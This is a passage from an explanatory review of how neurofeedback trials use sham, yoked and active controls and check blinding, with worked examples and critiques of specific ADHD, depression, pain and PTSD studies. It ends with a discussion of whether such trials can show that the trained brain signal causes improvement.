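A waiting-list control can make a treatment look better than it is. One possible reason, which Sorger and colleagues mention, is that people on the list may have a motive to stay depressed so that they still qualify when their turn comes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, which covers post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), includes nine randomised trials. The three with the largest effects all compared EEG neurofeedback with a passive control, and they also followed CRED-nf least closely.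 Three trials can't show that the weak control caused the large effects, but we would expect this pattern if E were still part of the result.

Training in the opposite direction is a more demanding test. Sorger and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group learned to produce a pattern of brain activity associated with liking a face, and another group learned to produce a pattern associated with disliking it. Faces they had rated as neutral became more appealing to the first group and less appealing to the second. A general belief in the training can't explain both changes if participants don't know which change is expected. But few researchers would want to train depressed patients towards a pattern that might make them worse.

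Zahn, Weingartner and colleagues (2019), in *Blame-rebalance fMRI neurofeedback in major depressive disorder*, compared two kinds of feedback in 28 people who had recovered from depression. While recalling events they felt guilty about, one group got better feedback for raising the correlation between two brain regions and the other for keeping it steady. Both groups received the same instructions, recalled the same kinds of memories and got feedback from the same regions. However, their chances of success may have differed. The display rewarded an increase only when the correlation rose more than one standard deviation above its recent average, and staying near that average was probably easier for someone who had learned nothing.

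Unequal difficulty is also the main problem with feedback from an unrelated signal. In *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Training of Amygdala Activity*, depressed patients in the experimental group saw feedback from the left amygdala, a region involved in emotion, while the control group saw feedback from a parietal region that the researchers thought had no role in regulating emotion. Control participants in such a study have a real signal to learn from, so the design tests whether feedback from the target region in particular is necessary. *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia* favors it over a replay for that reason. But Sorger and colleagues cite several studies in which participants never learned to control the comparison region, so the groups again differed in perceived success. The comparison region may also be connected to the target, so that training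 one partly trains the other. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback* describes a proposal to assign each control participant at random to one of several regions, in the hope that the peculiarities of each would average out.

Real feedback might help people discover a mental technique that works, such as a certain way of recalling a happy memory. They would then do better than a sham group, but anyone who learned the technique from a leaflet might do just as well. Researchers can test this by having a control group practice the technique without feedback, but only if they have a technique to suggest, which Taylor and colleagues did not. Sorger and colleagues suggest looking instead for an effect that only the trained signal should produce. In one experiment, participants unknowingly trained a pattern of visual activity that corresponded to lines at a particular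 angle. Their vision improved for lines at that angle but not at others. They could hardly have expected this, since they did not know which angle they had trained.

### Two trials that replay another person's session

With synthesised feedback, researchers must decide how often the display should show success. Yoking removes this decision, because each sham participant sees exactly what someone with real feedback saw. According to Jones, Vandewouw and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults*, apparent success matters because it keeps people motivated and can strengthen the placebo effect when the task is supposed to help them.

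Jones and colleagues plan to enrol 52 adults with borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships, in their trial, MIND-BPD. Participants first have a 45-minute mindfulness lesson, where they learn to label what they see, hear and feel in the moment. They then lie in the scanner and use this technique to move a white dot up a screen. For half of them, the dot rises when a brain network associated with demanding tasks is more active than the default mode network, which is associated with inward-directed thought. The others watch the dot move as it did in an earlier participant's session. The researchers considered using an unrelated brain region as the control but rejected it, because one region may be easier to regulate than another.

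Both groups have the lesson and use the mindfulness technique, so its benefits should cancel when the groups are compared. The trial can therefore show what five runs of feedback, twelve and a half minutes in total, add to mindfulness practice. If the groups have the same results, the feedback may have added nothing, even if both groups benefited from the session.

Lieberman et al. (2025) planned a trial with 72 people with PTSD in three equal groups. One group learns to lower activity in the amygdala, another learns to lower it in the posterior cingulate cortex, and the third, the sham group, sees a replay from one of the first two. Half of the sham group is matched to each kind of real training. Participants look at words connected with their trauma and try to lower a thermometer on the screen. All of them hear that they are regulating an area related to emotion, and none receives a suggested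 strategy. With two real groups, the trial can also test whether the choice of region matters. If both real groups succeed equally often, a difference between them can't be due to the general experience of controlling a brain signal.

Yoking complicates random assignment because a replay requires an earlier session. In MIND-BPD, each site must always have at least as many people getting real feedback as sham, and at most three more. The first participant at a site must get real feedback, and so must the next one whenever the groups are equal. In the PTSD trial, nobody can join the sham group until at least one person in each real group has finished the study. Staff who know these rules could guess some assignments, which is one reason to keep the running totals from those who assess patients. In MIND-BPD, only the imaging staff know the schedule. In Lieberman et al., one operator knows the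 assignments but takes no part in the assessments and has little contact with participants.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

Researchers can ask participants which group they think they were in. A common way to summarise the answers is Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare with two alternatives. For each group it is

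B = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / number of people in the group.

The index is +1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance. People who answer "I don't know" count only in its denominator. By rough convention, blinding is considered successful if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3.

In an invented trial with 26 people in each group, 13 people in the real group guess "real", 5 guess "sham" and 8 don't know, so B = (13 − 5)/26 = 0.31. In the sham group, 12 guess "real", 6 guess "sham" and 8 don't know, so B = (6 − 12)/26 = −0.23. The two groups believe almost the same thing, that their feedback was probably real, which is what the subtraction requires. This holds even though neither index is close to zero and the first looks like a failure of blinding. The sum of the two indices, 0.08, measures how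 far the groups' beliefs differ. If 15 sham participants had instead guessed "sham" and 5 "real", their index would be 0.38 and the sum 0.69. The expectation terms would then probably differ as well.

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an example from an acupuncture trial. All 42 patients who received the real treatment guessed correctly, for an index of 1. Of the 21 sham patients, 19 also believed they had received the real treatment, which gave the sham group an index of −0.81. The two indices add up to only 0.19. Someone who looked only at the first group would have concluded that the blinding had failed completely.

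The answers depend on how and when researchers ask. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that "I don't know" may reflect caution rather than real ignorance, and *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that researchers can get more of these answers by advising people to give them unless they are sure. Participants in MIND-BPD make a guess and rate their confidence in it, which should separate a hunch from a conviction. They do this at the end of the scanning session, before months of group therapy. Someone questioned after the therapy might guess "real" only because they felt better, and the index would then partly measure the outcome of treatment.

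In CRED-nf, Ros and colleagues list a control group as essential, and double-blinding wherever the design allows it, but they only encourage researchers to check whether the blinding worked and to record expectation, motivation and effort. A trial could therefore meet every essential requirement without testing whether E equals E′. Their example of a blinding check comes from a trial in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After 40 sessions, 32% of the children guessed their group correctly, 32% guessed wrongly, and 35% said they didn't know. The quoted figures don't separate the real group from the sham group, so we can't tell from them whether the two groups believed the same thing.

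### When participants notice

A replay matches the success that participants see but not their control over the display. A sham participant who relaxes and sees the thermometer climb anyway may suspect that their efforts don't affect it. According to Sorger and colleagues, participants noticed this in some yoked studies but not in many others. Many more studies did not monitor frustration or report whether the blinding had held. *Translating Neurocognitive Models of Auditory-Verbal Hallucinations into Therapy* warns that patients who notice may also become less engaged with the treatment, which would lower E′ by reducing effort as well as expectation.

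People are less likely to spot a mismatch when they see one summary after each attempt than when the signal updates continuously. The circle that Taylor and colleagues showed after each trial would suit a sham condition well in this respect. MIND-BPD and the PTSD trial both use continuous displays, and the PTSD trial shows a new reading every two seconds. Telling participants about the delay in the fMRI signal, as Lieberman et al. do, may make a fake signal harder to detect.

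Participants who know that some of them will get sham feedback may look for signs of it, and this can make even those getting real feedback suspicious. Sorger and colleagues describe trials that tell participants about a control treatment without explaining how it differs from the real one. They also think it may be acceptable not to tell participants about the control group until the study is over, if its members can then have the real training.

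Sorger and colleagues argue that regulating a brain signal is so difficult that many people with real feedback also feel they have no control over it. They cite an estimate that about 30% never learn to regulate the signal. Frustration may therefore be similar in both groups. But this argument weakens as training succeeds. The better people learn to move the real signal, the more their experience differs from that of someone watching a replay, and the harder it becomes to keep E and E′ equal.

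### Sham participants also regulate themselves

Members of the sham group concentrate, try out strategies and watch for results, just as the real group does. This effort may change the signal that the trial is meant to train, in which case the sham group would get some specific effect, contrary to the assumption so far.

Ninaus, Kober and colleagues (2013), in *Neural substrates of cognitive control under the belief of getting neurofeedback training*, tested what such effort does to the brain. They asked 20 volunteers in a scanner to control moving bars with their brain activity, but the bars were a recording. At other times the volunteers only watched moving or motionless bars. *The Self-Regulating Brain and Neurofeedback* (Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz, 2016) reports that people who tried to control the fake signal showed increased activity in the insula, the anterior cingulate, and motor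 and prefrontal areas. fMRI neurofeedback studies arguably train these regions most often.

If sham participants obtain a fraction k of the specific effect through their own efforts, the difference between the groups is no longer S but

difference = (1 − k)S,

even with perfect blinding. In the earlier example, sham participants who gained 2 of the 3 points in this way would improve by 9 in total and trail the real group by only 1. A small difference may then mean that the signal matters but that people can change it without feedback. The bias reverses when the aim is to lower activity that effort tends to raise. Sham participants might then push the signal the wrong way, making k negative and the difference too large.

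Researchers can check whether the trained signal also changed in the sham group, because the scanner records that group's brain activity even though the display doesn't use it. If the signal changed equally in both groups, they received much the same intervention on the brain, so equal symptoms afterwards provide little evidence about whether the signal matters. That result would still show that patients did not need accurate feedback to improve.

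A less engaging sham may not solve the problem, because if it is so dull or implausible that people stop trying, the groups again differ in expectation and effort. In *EEG-Based Neurofeedback in Athletes and Non-Athletes*, Zacarias, Bulathwatta and colleagues (2025) distinguish "active" shams, such as recorded or randomised brain signals, from "inert" ones, such as random tones or videos, and consider inert shams the better test. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 14 used an active sham and only 3 an inert one. The distinction is blurred, however, because neither a recording of another person's brain nor a random tone depends on the viewer's brain.

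Another option is to add a third group that practises the strategy without feedback, but this requires more participants. Sorger and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 26 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a large effect, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a difference of 0.5 requires about 64 people in each group. One early study of pain used five control conditions, but each group had only four to eight people.

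## What controlled neurofeedback trials found

A sham-controlled trial can test whether real feedback changes the trained signal more than sham does, and whether it improves symptoms more. The two results can differ, because people may learn to change the signal without feeling any better, or may feel better even though the signal stayed the same.

Recent studies have produced different combinations of results. Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children*, trained a brain rhythm in children with ADHD. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop neurofeedback reshapes preparatory brain states to bias subsequent pain processing*, trained a similar rhythm in healthy adults who were about to feel a painful laser pulse. The depression trial that Misaki and colleagues analysed and the connectivity study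 by Taylor and colleagues both tested whether neurofeedback reduced brooding.

| Study | Comparison | Did the signal change more with real feedback? | Did symptoms improve more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ADHD | Replay of another child's EEG | Yes | No |
| Misaki and colleagues, depression | Synthesised feedback | No | Yes, for brooding |
| Zhang and colleagues, pain | Other people's recorded EEG | Yes | Yes for intensity, no for unpleasantness |
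| Taylor and colleagues, mild depression | None | Unknown | Unknown |

The researchers report many results as Cohen's d, a difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative d for symptoms means that the symptoms fell or, in a comparison between groups, that they fell more with real feedback.

### A trained rhythm but no fewer symptoms in ADHD

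Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 51 children in Hong Kong, aged 6 to 12, to real or sham feedback. Three dropped out, leaving 26 children with real feedback and 22 with sham. The training targeted alpha waves, rhythms of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second (Hz) that may help the brain ignore distractions. Their frequency differs between people and drifts over time, so the researchers measured each child's peak alpha frequency before every session. They then rewarded power in the band from the peak to 2 Hz above it, relative to power in the band from 6 Hz below the peak to 1 Hz below it. A child with a peak at 9 Hz would have tried to raise the ratio of power at 9–11 Hz to power at 3–8 Hz. An aeroplane on the screen flew forward when the ratio rose. The children had eight sessions over four weeks, each with 30 to 40 minutes of training.

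In several earlier ADHD trials, the participants had barely learned to change the trained signal, so supporters of neurofeedback could blame the disappointing results on failed training. That explanation does not fit the trial by Wang and colleagues, because the ratio rose much more over the eight sessions with real feedback than with sham (d = 1.8), which is good evidence of target engagement. Wang and colleagues also counted a child as a learner if the ratio was higher in the last session than in the first. By this measure, 21 of the 26 children with real feedback learned (81%), compared with 8 of the 22 with sham (36%). This standard is low, since a ratio that only fluctuated at random would meet it about half of the time.

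Parents rated their children's symptoms on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 is average behaviour and higher scores are worse. Scores fell by 0.44 points from 0.89 in the real group, and by 0.42 points from 1.05 in the sham group. The difference between the groups was close to zero (d = −0.062). Six months later, the 34 families still taking part reported that most of the improvement had lasted, to about the same extent in both groups.

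The average improvement was almost the same in both groups, but the within-group effect sizes were −0.88 for real feedback and −1.26 for sham. The effect size was the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and it was larger for sham because the changes varied less from child to child in that group. Comparing these effect sizes would have misleadingly made the sham look better.

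With groups of 26 and 22 children, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was d = 0.829, nearly as large as the entire improvement in the real group. The 95% interval for d ran from −0.86 to 0.74, which on the rating scale means anything from an advantage of about 0.26 points for real feedback to one of about 0.23 points for sham. An advantage of 0.26 points would account for more than half of the improvement in the real group, so the trial can't exclude a useful specific effect. Wang and colleagues argue that low power alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the difference they observed was so small. But a small trial can easily produce a small difference by chance, so the interval is a better guide than the observed difference.

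Because parents supplied the ratings, it matters whether they knew which feedback their child was getting. Parents guessed correctly in 27 of 48 cases and the staff who ran the sessions in 29 of 48, and neither rate differed significantly from chance. Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why both groups improved. Parents may have seen an improvement because they expected one. The children also practised sitting still and watching a screen for most of an hour, while the staff praised them for trying and reminded them to breathe and concentrate, much as a behavioural therapist might.

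Real feedback outperformed sham on two of nine measures from tests of movement and attention. After training, children in the real group placed about 1.5 more pegs in a board with their non-preferred hand than before, compared with 0.2 more in the sham group (d = 1.09). They also responded faster on a computerised attention test (d = −1.21, where negative means faster). Both results remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons separately within the four pegboard measures and the five computer measures. A single correction across all nine would put both right at the usual significance threshold. Real feedback did not improve accuracy, either in telling targets from other stimuli or in avoiding false responses.

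These gains may still be real. Wang and colleagues note that a recent meta-analysis of neurofeedback for ADHD, by Westwood and colleagues, found a significant difference between groups only in processing speed. If both findings are correct, the training has a specific effect, but not on the symptoms parents seek treatment for.

Researchers in London found a similar result for symptoms using fMRI neurofeedback. They gave 88 boys with ADHD, aged 10 to 18, real or sham feedback from the right inferior frontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. After four one-hour sessions, parents reported fewer symptoms in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Adjusted for starting scores, the average score was 30.6 with real feedback and 28.7 with sham, where higher is worse. The boys who received real feedback showed more activity in the target region across the sessions, but this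 activity did not build up from run to run, and changes in it did not correlate with changes in symptoms (r = 0.001). An earlier trial by the same group, with 31 boys, had produced more encouraging results but had no sham condition. The larger trial was designed to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so it too could have missed a small benefit.

### Less brooding without a change in the target

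The rumination trial from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had the opposite result. Tsuchiyagaito and colleagues reported it in 2023, and Misaki and colleagues later reanalysed the data. Of the 43 patients, 22 received real feedback about the coupling between the posterior cingulate and the right temporoparietal junction, and 21 received an artificial signal with similar timing and a similar success rate. A questionnaire after the session indicated that patients did not know which feedback they had received.

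One week later, brooding had fallen considerably in the real group (d = −1.52) and hardly at all in the sham group (d = −0.23). Misaki and colleagues compared the two changes directly and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). Their test statistic implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.6, so the advantage of real feedback could be anywhere from modest to very large.

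The figure of −1.52 looks much larger than the improvements in the ADHD trial because the two papers calculate d differently. If Misaki and colleagues had divided the average change by the spread of the patients' individual changes, as Wang and colleagues did, they would have gotten about −1.1, a little smaller than the improvement in the ADHD trial's sham group. The real group in the depression trial therefore did not improve by an unusual amount, and the trial is persuasive because its sham group did not improve much.

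These results come from 34 of the 43 patients. Misaki and colleagues excluded patients whose head movements had spoiled more than 30% of the scan or who had fewer than five usable blocks of training. They kept 16 of the 22 patients with real feedback and 18 of the 21 with sham, so the real group lost twice as many patients. Exclusions after random assignment can make groups less comparable. For example, restless patients might both move more and respond less well to treatment. The trial's first report also found a reduction only in the real group, so the exclusions probably did not create the result, but they do make its size less certain.

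The coupling that patients were supposed to lower showed no sign of training. It did not change significantly from run to run (p = 0.45) or differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.75), and its change across runs did not differ significantly between them either (p = 0.64). Misaki and colleagues note that it stayed low throughout and conclude that patients on average regulated it in the intended direction. But it was no lower with real feedback than with sham, so it can't explain why brooding fell in only one of the groups. A small difference could have gone undetected in so few patients.

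An earlier analysis had suggested that the feedback changed connectivity between a neighbouring region, the retrosplenial cortex, and the same temporoparietal area. Among the 34 patients, this connectivity was lower with real feedback in the second training run and higher in the third. It was almost uncorrelated with the change in brooding (ρ = −0.035).

Misaki and colleagues therefore looked for whole-brain patterns that predicted who would improve. They estimated 27,028 connections between pairs of regions, once for the periods when patients regulated their thoughts and once for the brain's response to the feedback. They also multiplied the two values for each connection, which gives a high number when a connection is unusually strong, or unusually weak, in both. They fitted a statistical model to four fifths of the patients and used it to predict the change in brooding for the remaining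 fifth, then repeated this with 100 random divisions.

The best model combined connectivity during regulation with these products. It reached a median prediction score of 0.272, better than nearly all models trained on shuffled outcomes (p < 0.001). The most informative connections were spread over regions involved in mental control, noticing important events, and reward. They predicted improvement in both groups, and some sham patients who brooded less afterwards had connectivity similar to patients who improved with real feedback.

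The scores are difficult to interpret. A model that used only connectivity during regulation scored 0.194 and failed the comparison with shuffled data (p = 0.988), while a model with both kinds of connectivity and their products scored 0.190 and passed (p = 0.001). Two almost identical scores can have such different p-values only if the score expected by chance varies greatly between the models. The whole-brain pattern was drawn from thousands of candidate connections in only 34 patients, so it needs a test in new patients before anyone relies on it.

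Patients who thought they had regulated their brain activity well did not improve more, and neither did those who saw positive feedback for longer. This is mild evidence against the idea that brooding fell because patients saw themselves succeed. Misaki and colleagues also cite a similar trial in adolescents with Tourette syndrome, in which symptoms improved with real feedback but not with sham, although activity in the trained region did not change significantly.

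### Both answers positive, in a study of pain

Zhang and colleagues obtained the combination of results that supporters of neurofeedback hope for, though real feedback had only a small advantage over sham in reducing pain. They recruited 80 healthy adults and analysed data from 74, of whom 38 received real feedback and 36 sham. Participants watched a moving ball for 16 seconds before each laser pulse to the left hand. In the real group, the ball sank whenever alpha power over the part of the brain that registers touch in that hand fell below a threshold. Earlier work had linked higher alpha power before a painful stimulus to less pain.

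Every participant tried to keep the ball from sinking in one condition and only watched it in the other. Zhang and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of trying from the effect of accurate feedback, which most sham-controlled trials can't do. Trying to control the ball raised alpha power in the group given real feedback (p < 0.001). The increase in the sham group fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), which doesn't show that trying had no effect there. The increase was significantly larger with real feedback than with sham (p = 0.007).

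Ratings of pain intensity fell in both groups when participants tried to control the ball, and they fell more with real feedback (p = 0.02). Ratings of unpleasantness also fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Most of the relief did not depend on accurate feedback. On a measure of explained variation that runs from 0 to 1 (partial η²), trying to control the ball had an effect of 0.49 on pain intensity, while real feedback had an additional effect of 0.07.

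Even this additional effect may not be due to alpha waves. The sham display used recordings from people at rest, who were not learning to control anything. As participants with real feedback became better at raising their alpha power, their ball presumably stayed up more often than the sham group's. An eLife reviewer pointed out that the ball could itself create expectations about the next pulse, because a sinking ball might suggest more pain was coming. The reviewer asked Zhang and colleagues to show that both groups had seen equal success and to report whether the ball's final position predicted the pain rating.

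Participants' beliefs about which group they were in did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.36). This is reassuring but does not resolve the reviewer's objection, because someone who has no idea whether the feedback is real may still expect less pain when the ball is high. Yoked feedback would have dealt with much of this problem. The journal's editors judged the evidence for a neurofeedback-specific reduction in pain to be incomplete.

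### Does a link to one symptom rule out placebo?

Taylor and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge that symptoms might have improved through the placebo or Hawthorne effect. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among the 44 participants who trained on consecutive days, the change in coupling correlated with the change in brooding (r = 0.42) but not with the change in anxiety (r = −0.03). They argue that a general belief in the treatment would be unlikely to produce such a selective pattern.

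The researchers had reason to expect this selective pattern. *Depressive symptoms reduce when dorsolateral prefrontal cortex-precuneus connectivity normalizes after functional connectivity*, their first report on 19 of these participants, used anxiety as a control symptom because it appears to involve different brain circuits. If participants who believed in the training simply gave more cheerful answers to every question and also tried harder in the scanner, the fall in coupling should have correlated with the fall in anxiety too. The selective pattern counts against that explanation.

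The lack of a relation with anxiety does not count against a placebo effect that reduces rumination itself. According to the theory in the first report, people who ruminate spend more time in inward-directed thought, which makes activity in the two regions less negatively correlated. Anything that made people ruminate less, including hope, a good week or a friendly research team, would then lower the coupling as well. Anxiety would still show no relation to the coupling, because the coupling is not a marker of anxiety.

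Suppose, for example, that the training has no specific effect on three participants, but that expectation reduces their brooding by 1, 3 and 5 points. Because they ruminate less, their coupling falls by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. Expectation also reduces their anxiety, by 3, 4 and 3 points. The change in coupling correlates perfectly with the change in brooding and not at all with the change in anxiety, although a placebo effect caused every improvement. The selective correlation is evidence that coupling is a marker of brooding, but it can't show what made either one change.

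Anxiety, brooding and general depression all fell on average during the study and remained lower one and two months later, which also weakens the argument. The selectivity therefore appears only in how the changes varied from person to person.

Symptoms fell in all three training groups, with no significant differences between them, but the coupling did not fall in all three. It fell clearly in the group that trained on consecutive days for higher rewards (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations). It fell less, and not significantly, in the group that trained on consecutive days for lower rewards (0.30). In the group that trained on non-consecutive days, it moved slightly in the wrong direction (−0.11). Symptoms still improved in this last group, which is the closest the study has to a control group because its participants went through the same procedure without the intended change in the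 brain.

Taylor and colleagues assigned participants to groups based on when they, staff and scanners were available, rather than at random. Each group had only 21 to 24 members, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage in symptoms for the successful group. The difference between the groups' changes in coupling was also not significant in the main statistical model (p = 0.08 to 0.10).

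The correlation was strongest in the group whose coupling changed most. For brooding, it was 0.63 in the group that trained on consecutive days with higher rewards, 0.18 with consecutive days and lower rewards, and 0.05 with non-consecutive days. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that the training worked best under the first schedule. But with groups this small, the difference between 0.63 and 0.18 could be due to chance.

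The test that they used to compare the correlations with brooding and anxiety also needs a closer look. For correlations r₁ and r₂ from two separate groups of n people, the usual test is

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(2/(n − 3)),

where artanh is a transformation that makes the sampling error of a correlation nearly the same whatever its size. Inserting 0.42, −0.03 and 44 gives z = 2.16, close to the 2.12 that Taylor and colleagues report (p = 0.017, one-tailed). For the first 19 participants, the formula reproduces their result of 0.99. They therefore appear to have treated the two correlations as independent, although the same people supplied both.

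This mistake probably did not favour their conclusion. A correct test must account for the correlation between the changes in brooding and anxiety, which the main text does not give. If people who brooded less also tended to become less anxious, as seems likely, the correct z would be higher. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 3.0. The 25 participants the team added after the first report show a similar contrast on their own, with correlations of 0.40 for brooding and −0.17 for anxiety.

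The choice of anxiety questionnaire is a more serious concern. The correlation of −0.03 is for trait anxiety, or how anxious people generally feel. Taylor and colleagues preferred this measure because it covers a period comparable to that of the other questionnaires. They also measured state anxiety, or how anxious people feel at the moment, and its correlation with the change in coupling was 0.21. They call this a similar result because it was not significant either. But the formula above gives z = 1.1 for the difference between the correlations for brooding (0.42) and state anxiety (0.21), well short of significance. Allowing for a correlation of 0.5 between the two symptoms raises z only to about 1.4. The coupling followed brooding more closely than trait anxiety, but the study does not establish that it followed brooding more closely than state anxiety.

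According to the first report, the research needed a larger sample and better controls. The later study had the larger sample but no sham group, which would have made the selective correlation much more informative. If a sham group showed the same link between coupling and brooding, the link would not depend on the training. If coupling and brooding both changed less in the sham group than in the real one, the case for a specific effect would be much stronger.

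### Training in opposite directions

Nagle, Colasanti and colleagues (2026), in *Using functional MRI neurofeedback to modulate self-blame in major depressive disorder*, tested opposite directions of training in 20 patients with current depression. Each patient had one scanning session with feedback based on activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, which previous studies had linked to guilt. Ten patients received better feedback for raising this activity while recalling memories that made them feel guilty, and for lowering it while recalling memories that made them indignant at someone else. The other ten received better feedback for the reverse.

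Two weeks later, depression and self-esteem had improved in both groups, and Nagle and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Patients may have benefited from the attention, the passage of time or working through difficult memories. But the groups had not really changed their brain activity in opposite directions. At the group level, patients regulated the region as intended in only one of the four combinations, when the second group tried to raise the region's activity during indignation. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the direction of training would matter if two groups moved the signal in opposite directions.

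Nagle and colleagues had also expected both groups to improve. Earlier studies had found too little activity in this region during guilt in people with current depression, and too much in people who had recovered from it, so training in either direction could have helped. With ten patients per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The trial also had no sham-feedback or untreated group, so it cannot show how much patients would have improved without neurofeedback.

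Two earlier trials of neurofeedback for self-blame were more successful at changing the brain signal. Nagle and colleagues report that in the trial by Zahn and colleagues, which studied people who had recovered from depression, the group trained to raise the correlation between two brain regions during guilt succeeded in doing so. That group's self-esteem also improved relative to the control group's, though the effects on depressive symptoms were modest.

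*Self-blame in major depression*, a pilot trial in patients who were still depressed, compared neurofeedback with psychological strategies that patients applied on their own. As Nagle and colleagues summarise it, patients learned over three sessions to lower the connectivity between a temporal region and part of the subgenual cortex, and their symptoms fell by 46%. Patients who used only the psychological strategies improved just as much. Later research linked higher connectivity of this kind to a better chance of recovery, which has raised doubts about training patients to lower it. Without the comparison group, the large improvement after successful training would have looked like strong support for the target.

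### What the comparison group changes in PTSD trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* pools PTSD trials by type of control group. In five trials comparing EEG neurofeedback with a waiting list, usual care or no treatment, symptoms fell much more with neurofeedback (d = −1.32, 95% interval from −1.99 to −0.66). The only eligible trial comparing EEG neurofeedback with yoked feedback found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance (−0.43, from −1.09 to 0.23). In two trials comparing fMRI neurofeedback with sham, the pooled difference was practically zero (−0.05, from −0.63 to 0.54).

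Expectation and extra attention would produce this pattern, but the trials also differed in other ways. The two fMRI trials provided 32 and 90 minutes of training, while the five EEG trials without a sham provided between 150 and about 1,000 minutes. The smallest effect among those five was −0.50, close to the result of the one EEG trial with yoked feedback. Together, the three sham-controlled trials give a difference of −0.21, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.22 that includes both no benefit and a moderate one. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the yoked-feedback trial and very low for the other two comparisons.

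Among the five trials without a sham, those with longer training had effects 1.12 standard deviations larger than those with shorter training. In drug research, a larger effect at a higher dose is often evidence that the drug is responsible. It is much weaker evidence here because patients who train for longer also spend more time with staff and have more reason to expect a benefit, and without a sham, either could explain the larger effect.

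The brain measurements do not show that patients improved because they had learned to control the trained signal. In two of the EEG trials, patients learned to lower a signal that estimates activity in the amygdala and connected regions, but those who lowered it more successfully did not have a larger reduction in symptoms. In one of the fMRI trials, patients got better at lowering amygdala activity while they listened to an account of their own trauma, yet symptoms fell slightly more in the sham group, by 0.17 standard deviations (from 0.62 in favour of real feedback to 0.96 in favour of sham).

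## Why beating sham does not show that the trained signal is the cause

Suppose a neurofeedback trial randomly assigns participants to real or sham feedback, and the blinding works. The trained brain signal, X, changes more with real feedback than with sham, and the outcome, Y, improves more too. Even these results would not show that X causes Y. The Tulsa depression trial doesn't meet these conditions, because its target coupling changed no more with real feedback than with sham, but the pain study by Zhang and colleagues comes close.

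Such a trial shows that real feedback changed both X and Y. To conclude that Y changed because X did, we must also assume that the feedback had no other way of affecting Y. Random assignment can't justify that assumption, because the researchers randomised what people saw on the display, not X itself. Participants changed X by whatever mental or neural route they found, and that route may also have affected Y. *Identification of interacting neural populations* (2023), a review of statistical methods, accepts evidence that X causes Y only where confounding is highly improbable, for example where a randomised procedure sets X itself.

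A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let Z be some other brain activity that drives X, and let all three letters stand for changes during training, with Y counted as points of improvement:

X = Z, Y = bX + cZ.

Here b is the effect of X on symptoms, and c is the effect that Z has by routes that bypass X. If real feedback raises Z by 2 units more than sham does, X also rises by 2 units more, and symptoms improve by 2(b + c) points more. The trial can therefore measure the sum of b and c but not b alone:

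| Effect of X (b) | Effect of Z that bypasses X (c) | Advantage of real feedback in X | Advantage in symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows show the same trial results, although X causes all of the improvement in one and none of it in the other. Comparing individuals doesn't distinguish the two cases, since people who changed X more would improve more in both.

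### What counts as an intervention on X

The philosopher James Woodward, who developed the interventionist account of causation, set out what an experimenter must do to X to find out whether it causes Y. Kvamme, Ros and Overgaard (2022), in *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain-behavior causality?*, apply his four conditions to neurofeedback. In plain words, they are:

1. The intervention changes X.
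2. It takes over control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. It affects Y only through X, if at all.
4. It is not correlated with any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives examples of what goes wrong when these conditions aren't met. A drug with no effect of its own may still seem to work because being treated has a placebo effect, which violates the third condition. An experimenter would violate the fourth by checking the air pressure and setting a barometer's dial by hand to match. The dial would still predict storms, though it doesn't cause them.

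A good sham controls for the placebo effect but not for Z, other brain activity that causes Y. Kvamme and colleagues argue that neurofeedback therefore fails the fourth condition, because researchers can't be sure that the training is independent of Z. Such a Z seems to violate the second and third conditions too, because X still depends on Z throughout the training, and Z gives the feedback a route to Y that bypasses X.

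Neurofeedback is prone to this problem because it works partly by reinforcement. If Z drives X and occurs close enough in time to the reward, the training may reinforce both. Sham feedback can't control for this, because a fake score rewards neither. In an early pain study by deCharms and colleagues, cited by Kvamme and colleagues, participants learned to lower activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and those who succeeded reported less pain. DeCharms and colleagues warned that another region might have driven the change. When people learn to lower activity in the amygdala, activity in prefrontal regions usually rises.

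The neurofeedback problem concerns activity that comes before X and has its own influence on Y. Activity that comes after X does not raise this problem. A painkiller relieves a headache through a series of chemical processes, and it is still a cause of the relief. On Woodward's account, it is a contributing cause, whereas a direct cause would change Y even if every other variable under consideration stayed fixed.

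### Car parks and muscles

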